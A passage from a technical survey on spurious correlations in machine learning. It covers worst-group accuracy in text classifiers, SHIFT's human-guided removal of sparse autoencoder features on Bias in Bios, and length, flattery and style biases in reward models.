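The two models with zeros in the first column had an overall accuracy of 88.6% and the same F1 score as a model that calls every comment harmless, so the zeros are not evidence of a shortcut. At the larger sizes, the generative version always had the lowest worst-group accuracy, and a hybrid usually had the highest. BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture and pretraining, and each language model ran with a single seed, so the comparison between the GPT-2 versions is more informative than the one with BERT. The GPT-2 comparison suggests that scoring the whole text lowers worst-group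 accuracy, perhaps because every word that reflects the cue contributes to the score.

### Removing a cue by inspection

When no example breaks the correlation between a feature and the label, a person can still say the feature is irrelevant if a method points it out. UNMASK points out features by listing text patterns, and other methods do so by examining the model's internals.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) looks for shortcuts using image-language models, which represent pictures and words in one space. A probe's weight vector for a class is also in that space, so the method can find the words closest to it. It discards words that are relevant to any class and treats the closest remaining ones as likely shortcuts. It needs no counterexamples in the training or validation data. Many of the cues it found persisted after the whole network was fine-tuned and also affected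 other networks, cutting accuracy on the ImageNet classes tested by up to 95%.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) went on to remove the cue in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their procedure, SHIFT, uses a sparse autoencoder, as Ahsan and colleagues' muting method does, but a person chooses which of its numbers, called features, to set to zero. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, with a training set that contained only male professors and female nurses:

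1. Fit a linear probe on the language model's activations to tell professors from nurses.
2. Find the sparse features that most affect the probe's output.
3. Have a person read text that activates each feature and decide whether it concerns the profession or something irrelevant, such as gender.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero inside the model.
5. Optionally, refit the probe on the same biased biographies with those features still switched off.

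On a small language model, the original probe correctly identified the profession of about 62% of people in a balanced test set. Removing the features that a person had judged to be related to gender raised this to about 88%, and refitting the probe raised it to 93%, matching a probe trained on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 24% to 89%, compared with 92% for the balanced probe. With that human judgement, the biased biographies were enough to train a good probe.

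The profession and gender features in this task were easy to tell apart, which may not be typical. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes on sparse features when data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. These probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Sparse features helped expose spurious correlations and poor-quality labels, but simpler methods could too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly concludes that sparse autoencoders show promise when the spurious feature is simple but often fail on data unlike the training data.

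These results don't contradict the success of SHIFT, because Kantamneni and colleagues mainly asked whether sparse features make better probes, while SHIFT uses them to let a person choose what the probe may rely on. But SHIFT depends on the autoencoder having a recognisable feature for the cue, and on removing that feature without losing much of the core signal.

### Length and style in reward models

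A reward model gives a score to each answer that a language model produces, and training then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The reward model itself usually learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If $z_+$ is its representation of the preferred answer and $z_-$ that of the other, the loss for a linear last layer with weights $w$ is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-w^\top(z_+ - z_-)}\right).$$

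Fitting a linear reward model to preference pairs, with the representations held fixed, is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' representations, so the argument for refitting a last layer also applies. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs, length is a useful cue for predicting preference. Giving the other 30% of pairs 7/3 times the weight removes the correlation between length and preference.

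Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this kind of bias directly. They made pairs of answers that differed in one of five features (length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and compared models' preferences with people's. The models preferred the answer with more of the feature over 60% of the time, and they disagreed with people about 40% of the time. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's scores (0.36).

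To correct this, they fine-tuned the models on additional pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the worse one. This about halved the difference in how often models and people favoured the exaggerated answer, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but only reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Some of the remaining disagreement may be unrelated to these features, since people also disagree with one another about which answer is better. The models' performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

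The 2026 experiment on paired text features included a smaller test of reward models. If a style feature had outweighed its paired feature in ordinary classification, it also tended to determine the reward when good answers in the training pairs always had that style.
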